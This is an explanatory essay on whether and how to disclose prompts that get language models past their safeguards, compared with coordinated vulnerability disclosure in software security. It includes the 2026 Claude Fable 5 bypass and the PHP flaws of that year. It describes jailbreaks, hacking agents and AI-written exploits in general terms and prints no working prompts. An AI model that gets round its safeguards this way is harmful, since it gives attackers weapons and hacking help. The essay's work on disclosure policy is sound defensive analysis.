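# Restricted disclosure of prompts that draw harmful capabilities out of language models

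## What makes a prompt dangerous to publish

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or breaking into computers. People keep finding prompts that get around these refusals. Restricted disclosure means telling some people about such a discovery while withholding part of it, usually the prompt itself, from everyone else.

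Suppose a researcher finds two paragraphs that, when placed around a question about hacking or chemical weapons, make several commercial models give an answer they would otherwise refuse. The researcher is the first to decide what happens to the text, and could post it, send it to the companies, describe it in a paper without the working parts, or delete it. Other people will bear most of the consequences, and posting the text cannot be undone.

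The text of such a prompt is dual-use information, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A developer needs it to reproduce the fault and test a repair, and an attacker needs it to get the forbidden answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives the standard example from computer security, where the ability to find a weakness helps both those who want to break in and those who want to repair it first. One use can outweigh the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, aims to block some work outright, such as writing ransomware, because it helps attackers far more than defenders.

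Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop harmful output. They include refusal training, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow. Some, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), unlock only requests that the company had blocked out of caution and that were probably harmless. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a field. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, uses the term more broadly for text that works even across unrelated fields, citing one from the early days of ChatGPT that people could add to almost any question.

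A prompt can be dangerous without being a jailbreak. An elicitation prompt is any prompt, with or without supporting software, that draws out an ability the model does not show by default. Jailbreaks are one kind, and hacking agents are mostly another. These agents are programs that repeatedly ask a model for the next step in an attack, run that step and give the model the result. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audited 54 papers that introduced such agents. Nine papers reported getting round a model's safeguards, and three had picked models with weaker ones. The audit recorded no bypass in the other 42, so a finder who checks only for broken safeguards would miss most of these cases.

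### The prompt, the method and the output

A finder usually holds more than the text, and the parts carry different risks.

A prompt is the exact wording, which anyone can copy and use until the developer blocks it. A method is the general recipe for building such prompts. Fewer people can use a method because it takes some skill with language models, but it still works after the developer blocks any single prompt, and it may well work on next year's models. CNAS ranks jailbreaks by how many people can get hold of them, and accordingly places an openly published prompt above an openly published technique.

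A model's output, such as a working attack on a piece of software or instructions for a weapon, is dangerous even without the model, and changing the model doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this. A single output, such as a serious and previously unknown flaw in widely used software, can raise the rating even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

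People disagree about which of these parts to withhold. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, and would let researchers describe their work "at a high level" once a fix is in place or an agreed period has run out. (Both have found universal jailbreaks; Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.) This leaves unclear how much of the method researchers could publish, since a high-level description can be one sentence on the type of trick or enough to rebuild it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, are stricter. They ran known jailbreaks against eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They report how well broad families of attack did, but withhold the prompts, the code and the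 procedures for transforming a request.

### From full publication to silence

The choice is wider than "publish or don't".

| Choice | What goes out | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Prompt, method and results, to everyone | Anyone can check the claim and build on it |
| Staged disclosure | More detail, or a wider audience, at each step | Defenders get a head start |
| Redacted publication | Findings and a general description, without the working prompt or harmful output | The public gets a warning without a usable tool |
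| Restricted distribution | The full information, to selected recipients only | People who can repair or verify the flaw work with the real text |
| Silence | Nothing | The finder adds nothing to what attackers know |

Maple and colleagues combine redacted publication with restricted distribution. The public sees overall grades and error rates, while authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the prompts and records under controlled conditions. Staged disclosure came to AI from computer security, where researchers commonly warn the software's maker before they tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

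Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research: public, public with redactions, controlled access, and delayed release. None allows silent withholding, so even a researcher who delays release would have to announce immediately that something is missing and why, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Navaie worries that people could use an exception for dangerous information as cover for leaving out whatever they would rather not show.

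Actual practice is much looser. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited, 21 released their code and six more printed the offensive prompts without it. Four cited security reasons for withholding or restricting their material. The remaining 23 did not mention availability, so readers cannot tell whether material was left out from caution or indifference.

### The case for openness

Defenders cannot fix a vulnerability they do not know about, and the person who finds one rarely knows who all the defenders are. A universal jailbreak may work on models from companies the finder has never dealt with, and on products that other firms have built on those models. Publication reaches all of these companies, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that it can also bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on a solution.

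Publicity also pushes companies to act. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many of the large developers, but still finds that they dispute how serious a jailbreak is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires secrecy from its participants, while its programme for hacking is open to anyone and permits publication once the timing is agreed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, not to the size of the risk.

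That pressure came from a public dispute in June 2026, which also shows what happens when outsiders cannot check a claim. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". Two weeks later, CNAS could still say only that the severity was contested. Anthropic eventually reported that every model it tested, including smaller and older ones, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, a widely used model was unavailable for more than two weeks over help that attackers could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic's post includes no prompts, so readers cannot check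 the claim.

These arguments do not all require publishing the same material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level. The researchers acknowledged that drawing attention to this was hazardous, but they published because they believed concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk. They left out every operational detail. Such a warning requires publishing the results but not the prompts. To check a jailbreak, someone has to run the actual prompt, but not everyone needs access to it.

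### The case for restriction

People on this side tend to use vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, an accurate, well-tested prompt is a worse hazard than a shoddy one.

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Working prompts and harmful outputs are both data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out in detail without further help, which roughly describes a jailbreaking method. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even if it is already known. Adversaries have to search among countless ways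 to do harm, and announcing which ones are potent shortens the search. Even reporting only that a certain model has a universal jailbreak shortens it a little. Any of these can produce what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which an enemy learns something that makes them stronger and therefore a greater threat.

The attention hazard makes sense of an otherwise odd choice in the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues invented no attacks. Everything they ran came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and yet they will not say which attacks they ran. An attacker would get more from a short list of known tricks that still work than from the unsorted literature. (They have another reason as well: developers could train their models against the listed attacks and score better without becoming any more robust.)

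A dangerous prompt takes much less knowledge to use than most dangerous research. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made attack software extends this zone to "script kiddies", who run other people's code without understanding it. A prompt extends it further, to anyone with a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices.

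A researcher who withholds a prompt today can still publish it next month, but one who publishes it cannot take it back. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one.

Someone who copies a prompt still has to carry out the attack, and for some weapons the materials may be harder to get than the instructions. Bostrom catalogues these harms but expressly leaves open how they weigh against the benefits of information. He also warns that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

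### Two tests from computer security

Computer security researchers have long had the same argument about publishing exploit code, which is software that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. During the GPT-2 dispute, AI researchers adopted almost all of that field's reasoning, arguing that attackers will build the thing anyway, that defenders need to see it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that this reasoning holds for software because of particular facts about software. Their framework has a dozen or so parts, but the comparison between prompts and exploit code depends on two questions.

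**Can defenders fix the flaw while it is secret?** Software developers often can. A patch takes weeks, removes the flaw completely and spreads through automatic updates, so a short period of secrecy gives them time to fix the problem. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no cheap repair, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

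Prompts fall somewhere between flaws that can be fixed after publication and flaws that can't. A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once. Within three weeks of the export controls, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also caused more refusals of harmless coding requests. That result covers only one technique, and Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

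Publishing a prompt is more dangerous when attackers would not otherwise find it, or another that does the same job, because publication then gives them a capability they would have lacked. Finding such a prompt independently is called rediscovery. If attackers will rediscover it anyway, secrecy gains little time and mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Shevlane and Dafoe add two cautions. The finder should consider attackers as a whole, not just the state agencies that could discover anything for themselves. The finder should also not justify publication by saying that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, since everyone in the field could say that, and should instead ask what rule the whole field should follow.

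Anthropic remarks in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. If jailbreaks are harder to patch, they need to be kept secret longer, which should be possible if they are also harder to find. However, testers do find universal jailbreaks by combining public tricks, so the difficulty of finding one varies a lot between models.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They were thinking of systems that fake voices and text, which exploit human habits that nobody can patch. A jailbreak exploits a product, which a company controls if the model is hosted, so their questions apply to prompts better than their answer does. Neighbouring fields also have little data to settle the matter. *Autonomous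 Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, still describes the balance between attack and defence in that field as unsettled, and finds no public benchmark that measures it for fully autonomous systems.

The answers can also differ between the prompt, the method and the output of a single discovery. A developer may block the prompt within a week while the method keeps producing new ones. If the output describes a previously unknown flaw in someone else's software, the people who have to fix it don't work for the model's developer.

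## How exploit code is released

Someone whose model has produced a working attack on another company's software can follow coordinated disclosure, a procedure much older than language models. The finder tells the affected developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Security researchers settled on this after years of argument over exploit code, but they still disagree about how long to wait and whom to tell in the meantime.

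### From private report to public exploit

The finder of a flaw deals mainly with the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. A coordinator can help when the two cannot reach each other or when one flaw affects many vendors. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes the *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC advises assuming that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well.

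A typical case runs like this:

1. The finder sends a private report, usually to a security email address, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that the company and its models find in other people's software, promises reproduction steps or a working demonstration where possible.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw. At PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, no report gets a verdict until a member of the security team has read it and tried to reproduce it, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*.
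3. The vendor writes a fix, often with the finder's help. First attempts sometimes miss part of the problem or introduce a new one.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, the agreed period during which they keep it secret. Companies that ship the software inside their own products may join at this point so that they can prepare updates.
5. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions are affected and how to update. The advisory carries a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalogue.
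6. The finder publishes the technical details, and perhaps a proof of concept, which is exploit code that only shows the flaw is real.

People argue most about the last step, publishing exploit code. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes proofs of concept and defends the practice in its disclosure rules. Administrators use the code to decide which patches are urgent, and security companies use it to test whether they can detect an attack. The team argues that an attacker would almost always need to do substantial work to make the code usable, because a modern attack chains several flaws together and a proof of concept normally demonstrates only one. It concedes that "full chain" exploits are an exception.

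A software researcher can prove that a flaw exists with code that crashes a program but doesn't take over the computer. Jailbreak prompts have no obvious equivalent. The finder can demonstrate one on a harmless question, but the text around the question is already the full attack.

### Where the deadlines came from

In the early 1990s vendors and CERT/CC kept reports private until a patch was ready, and some vendors never produced one. Researchers who had lost patience began posting flaws on open mailing lists, notably Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They argued that vendors would only fix what the public could see, a position known as full disclosure. Public posting did get vendors to fix flaws, but it also gave attackers the details on the same day.

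CERT/CC moved closer to the researchers' position in October 2000, when it announced that it would publish every new flaw within 45 days, patched or not (Menke 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Vendors preferred what they called "responsible disclosure", in which they controlled the timing. Many researchers resented the implication that anything else was irresponsible, and in 2010 Microsoft began using the word "coordinated" instead.

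For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when flaws were made public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Since attackers regularly find the same flaws independently, users were exposed all that time without knowing it. Project Zero therefore gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix and states this deadline in its first message. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix, then publishes. If it doesn't, the team publishes on day 90. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw at all, the team makes its report public without waiting for the deadline.

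Other organisations use very different clocks:

| Rule-maker | Time allowed | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days for a fix, plus 30 for users to install it | Up to 14 extra days if a fix is imminent; a 7-day deadline if attackers are already using the flaw |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Earlier if attacks are under way; later if, for example, an industry standard has to change |
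| OpenAI | No fixed limit | Publishes with the vendor's consent, or without it if attacks have begun or the vendor does not act |

Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, with no comparison group, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying work on other people's reports.

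OpenAI, by contrast, leaves its disclosure timeline open-ended because it expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, than maintainers can fix on a schedule. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this timeline "developer-friendly". The concern is reasonable for volunteer maintainers, who can't hire people to clear a backlog, but the policy returns to the arrangement that Google's researchers abandoned, and OpenAI doesn't explain what will make a slow vendor hurry.

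### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that added a step at the start of its disclosure process. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor and the product and give the date of the report and the deadline, but release no technical details (Willis, 2025). The team was still updating its public list in November 2026.

A chipmaker may finish a fix and pass it to phone manufacturers, who then take months to put it into their own updates, a delay that users rarely see. A manufacturer that knows a fix is coming can ask for it.

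Announcing a flaw is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Willis replies that every complex program has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that one more exists. This argument works well for an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, but less well for a chatbot that has withstood months of testing, because an attacker who hears that a universal jailbreak exists has learned something new.

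### Embargoes among many recipients

A flaw in open-source software is harder to handle, because dozens of organisations may need the fix at the same moment. Linux distributions are complete operating systems that different groups assemble from thousands of separately maintained programs. If one distribution ships a fix early, attackers can study the fix and target users of the others.

The distributions coordinate through two private mailing lists, whose rules appear in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. An embargo can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. The limit can be much shorter than Project Zero's because reporters normally go to the program's own developers first and bring the flaw to the list only when a fix is ready or nearly ready.

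Members of the list may not share the information, or even hint at it, outside the few colleagues who need it to prepare the fix. They also may not quietly use it to protect their customers. Anyone who causes a leak must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate, and explain how they will prevent another. To join, a distribution needs at least a year's public record of shipping fixes within ten days of disclosure, since a slow member would get the secret without being able to use it. Someone the community already trusts must also vouch for the distribution, and its application is discussed in public.

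Most embargoes stay within the limit. Openwall logged 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The longest lasted almost 58 days, so the limit is less firm in practice than in the written rules.

Openwall's lists have a separate rule for exploit code. Once the embargo ends, the reporter must publish enough for outsiders to fix the flaw, but may hold back an exploit that isn't essential to the description. Openwall encourages reporters to release the exploit within 1 to 30 days, and suggests matching the delay to how long others would need to write their own. A reporter who follows this suggestion has to estimate that time instead of declaring the code too dangerous to release.

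### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft shares details more widely than these lists do, and with companies that don't fix the flaw themselves. Its Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, tells makers of antivirus and network-security products about flaws shortly before the monthly patches come out. Once a patch is out, attackers compare the old and new versions of the software to find what changed. Advance notice lets security companies have a detection rule ready on patch day, instead of starting work at the same time as the attackers. The rule protects customers who take weeks to install the patch.

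Members sign confidentiality agreements, and at least one member has broken its agreement. In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from another computer. Within days a proof of concept appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised the data packet in it as the one he had written for his report. Microsoft traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member of the programme, and expelled the company that May.

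The second case is less clear. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within a company. The first attacks came on 7 July, the day programme members received their final notice and the day before Microsoft released its patch. Outside researchers suspected a leak because of the timing, and Microsoft investigated. But attackers had known for weeks that there was a flaw to find, because a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May. The July patch was also incomplete, which gave them another way in.

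In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to programme members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments, including China. Those members now get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The limit applies whether or not a particular company has leaked anything. A Chinese member could keep its agreement with Microsoft and still be legally required to report flaws to the state.

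Project Zero declines requests from third parties for early copies of its reports, even from organisations affected by a reported flaw, because it has seen such sharing cause leaks, slow down patches and lead to arbitrary decisions about who gets copies.

### Hosts and export laws

Sites that host code, along with finders and vendors, help decide what becomes public. In March 2021, about a week after Microsoft released patches for flaws in its Exchange email software, a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof of concept on the code-sharing site GitHub. Attackers were using the flaws to break into companies' email, and tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. GitHub removed the code within hours, but researchers pointed out that the site, which Microsoft owns, hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products.

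GitHub asked for comments and published a new policy in June that explicitly permits dual-use security research, including exploit code. GitHub may still restrict an item in rare cases of widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack or malware campaign that is using the site to deliver its code. Whether GitHub restricts an item therefore depends mainly on how attackers are using it, and much less on how dangerous it would be if misused.

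The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which about forty countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, who later joined the US technical experts renegotiating the text, recalls that the wording also covered vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. A researcher might have needed an export licence to send an exploit to a vendor in another country.

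The members added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in December 2017, after four years of legal uncertainty about ordinary bug reports. Moussouris thinks the June 2026 controls on Claude Fable 5 repeated the mistake by taking a tool away from defenders without slowing attackers. She is not neutral, since her company helps others handle vulnerability reports, but she had read the Amazon report that prompted the controls, unlike most of the people arguing about it.

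### How attacks change after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attempts to break in. They compared secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with a patch. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks spiked and then declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. The most likely explanation is that attackers learn about a secret flaw by reading its patch.

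In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

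Those figures are weaker evidence against publication than they seem. Bilge and Dumitraş selected flaws that attackers already had, so their data cannot show how often publication gives attackers something new. Many more attackers had each flaw after disclosure than the careful few who had it before, but many of their targets had a patch by then. Neither study cleanly separates the effect of announcing a flaw from that of releasing exploit code for it, which is the comparison a finder would most want.

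Project Zero maintains that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes no meaningful difference to what attackers can do. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build on its reports could have found or obtained another equally useful flaw. This is compatible with the large increases in the 2012 study, because Project Zero usually releases only one part of an exploit chain, and most attackers wait for finished tools. The team's position therefore depends on how much work is needed to turn a report into an attack.

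### Exploits made by AI

That work has become much cheaper. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave an agent built on GPT-4 a set of 15 flaws that were public but not yet patched everywhere. With the CVE description the agent exploited 87% of them, at an estimated cost of $8.80 for each success. Without the description it managed 7%. The advisory, which exists to help defenders, supplied most of what the agent needed. (The researchers withheld the agent's prompt from general release at OpenAI's request and offered it to people who asked, an early example of restricted distribution for an elicitation prompt.)

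Fifteen flaws is a small sample, and many were in simple web software. Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, tested a system on 841 flaws. For each one, the system read the catalogue entry and related material such as the patch, rebuilt the vulnerable program, wrote an exploit and checked that it ran. It succeeded on 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their results suggest a minimum for what attackers can do now.

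In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws, later named Dirty Frag, let an ordinary user take control of a machine. Following the kernel's usual practice, Kim shared the fix in public without mentioning security and told a closed list of engineers what it was for. They agreed to an embargo until 12 May, but someone else published an exploit on 7 May. Kim then released his own at the maintainers' request, although The Record reported that no patch was yet available to users.

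The researcher SiCk explained on a public mailing list, in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), that he had built his exploit from the public fix and had never heard of the embargo. Many people had assumed that a member of the private list had broken it. Openwall's rules normally treat a flaw as public once the fix is, but make an occasional exception for kernel fixes that don't look like security work. The exception depends on nobody noticing what the fix is for. Project Zero has long held that a public patch usually amounts to disclosure, and this is harder to dispute now that AI can cheaply analyze every change to a popular program. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) recounts the episode.

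### Whether to keep embargoes at all

Maintainers had begun arguing about this a week earlier. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, was receiving a flood of reports about flaws that researchers had found with language models. He was tempted to treat all of the flaws as "trivially discoverable by others" and handle them in the open. Stanley (2026) also gave practical reasons in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. His teams were handling so many secret reports that they kept breaking embargoes by accident, and overworked developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help with fixes. Handling the flaws in public would also let a much wider group share the work.

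Colleagues told him that AI services take about six months to add new data to a model, far longer than any embargo, and that some business contracts forbid it. They also objected to the word "trivially", arguing that searching with a language model is slow and expensive, and that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

Dahlman (2026), replying in the same thread, wrote that if someone can find a flaw by running a small free model on a desktop computer, others have probably found it already, but they may not have found one that cost Anthropic "tens of thousands of dollars" in computing. He also doubted that openness would reduce anyone's work, because AI had made flaws easier to report without making them equally easy to fix, and every public emergency interrupts the people fixing them. Stanley's position changed little, and he still wanted to keep embargoes but use them only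 when necessary.

People also disagreed about who should get advance notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the kernel security team said the team could not notify anyone early without having to "tell everyone about everything", a condition he attributed to government agencies (quoted in a Hacker News discussion with the user xeeeeeeeeeeenu, 2026). In another thread, where a participant had said that all early-disclosure lists leak, zmanion proposed giving the main distributions a week, arguing that a leak would be no worse than telling nobody. That is true if everyone would otherwise learn of the flaw at the same moment, but not if the leak quietly reaches a few attackers, who then have a week in which no one else is looking.

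### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest test of an embargo so far came that autumn. An external audit of PHP in 2024 had led a developer to the first signs of a fault in how the language behaves when it runs out of memory, but nobody could show a practical attack. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that its security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on which of several imperfect fixes to ship and let the work stall and restart for months. No outside finder had set a deadline.

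On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with AI tools, reported a working attack that could take over a server without a password. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it two weeks later. Fixing it became the top priority. The companies involved kept quiet because current models can write exploits for new flaws so quickly that any gap between announcement and patch would be dangerous (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). The plan was to give the largest web hosts the fixes before the public.

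Two PHP flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, until someone posted their CVE identifiers, severity and affected versions on Hacker News on the afternoon of 20 October. The post contained no exploit. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post gave a release date for the patches that the PHP team contradicted. Many sites went offline as a precaution before the team released the patches on 21 October, earlier than it had intended.

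OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a report from a company that runs honeypots, records the first suspicious request about seven hours after the leak and sixteen hours before the patch. Amazon's sensors had already picked up an attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, so somebody had either obtained the details from inside the embargo or found the flaw independently.

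Exploit attempts multiplied after the patches were released. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October. Only two succeeded against the company's deliberately vulnerable servers, which were the sensors that could measure success. Both came from one address, a week after the patch. However, sensors can't show what a skilled attacker does to a chosen target. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls after attacks, which it linked to China, on targets in four countries.

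In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked, but that everyone had also been lucky. The flaws were hard to exploit, which gave sites more time to patch than an easier flaw would have. The large hosts had patched early, but millions of smaller sites had not and depended on attackers being slow.

On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that these included an incomplete fix from the October release. Anyone studying the October patch had four weeks to notice what it missed.

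## Judging how serious the prompt is

PHP's maintainers let one flaw wait for months while it looked theoretical, then made it their top priority after a researcher used it to take over a server. Their response changed because they now thought the same flaw was more serious. Someone who finds a dangerous prompt similarly has to estimate how serious it is before deciding anything else.

Keeping a prompt secret hinders defenders and outside checkers to much the same degree whatever the prompt does, but the benefit of secrecy depends almost entirely on how much the prompt would help attackers. The finder may as well publish a prompt that gives attackers nothing they lack, since hiding it protects nobody. Months of secrecy would be well worth it if the prompt would let an amateur shut down a hospital's computers.

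Developers also need ratings because they can expect many reports, and a company that treated every one as an emergency would soon have nobody free for the real emergencies. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some harmful ones. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible prompt.

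### Nineteen days offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 had much heavier safeguards and went to the public. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5's safeguards had to restrict powerful capabilities. The company doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal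 jailbreak.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers' report reached US officials. CNAS mentions similar findings at several other companies and says the Commerce Department stepped in after Anthropic neither fixed the safeguards immediately nor took Fable 5 offline.

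The department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig and CNAS both describe the order as the first of its kind.

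On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after switching it off. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What the Amazon report showed

The government has published very little of its reasoning. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He did not explain in that statement what had been wrong with the model.

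There is still a fair case for acting first. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, so a credible report that they had failed was alarming until somebody established what had got through. Waiting risked an attack that nobody could undo, whereas officials could lift an order later. This argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which the order also covered. Its users were trusted partners doing defensive work, and a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from them.

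Anthropic argued from the start that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor, relatively simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After more than two weeks of review, it said that many less capable models had identified the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also named eight models that could match Fable 5 on the exploit demonstration, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. Requests that trigger Fable 5's repaired safeguards now go to Opus 4.8, which is on both lists.

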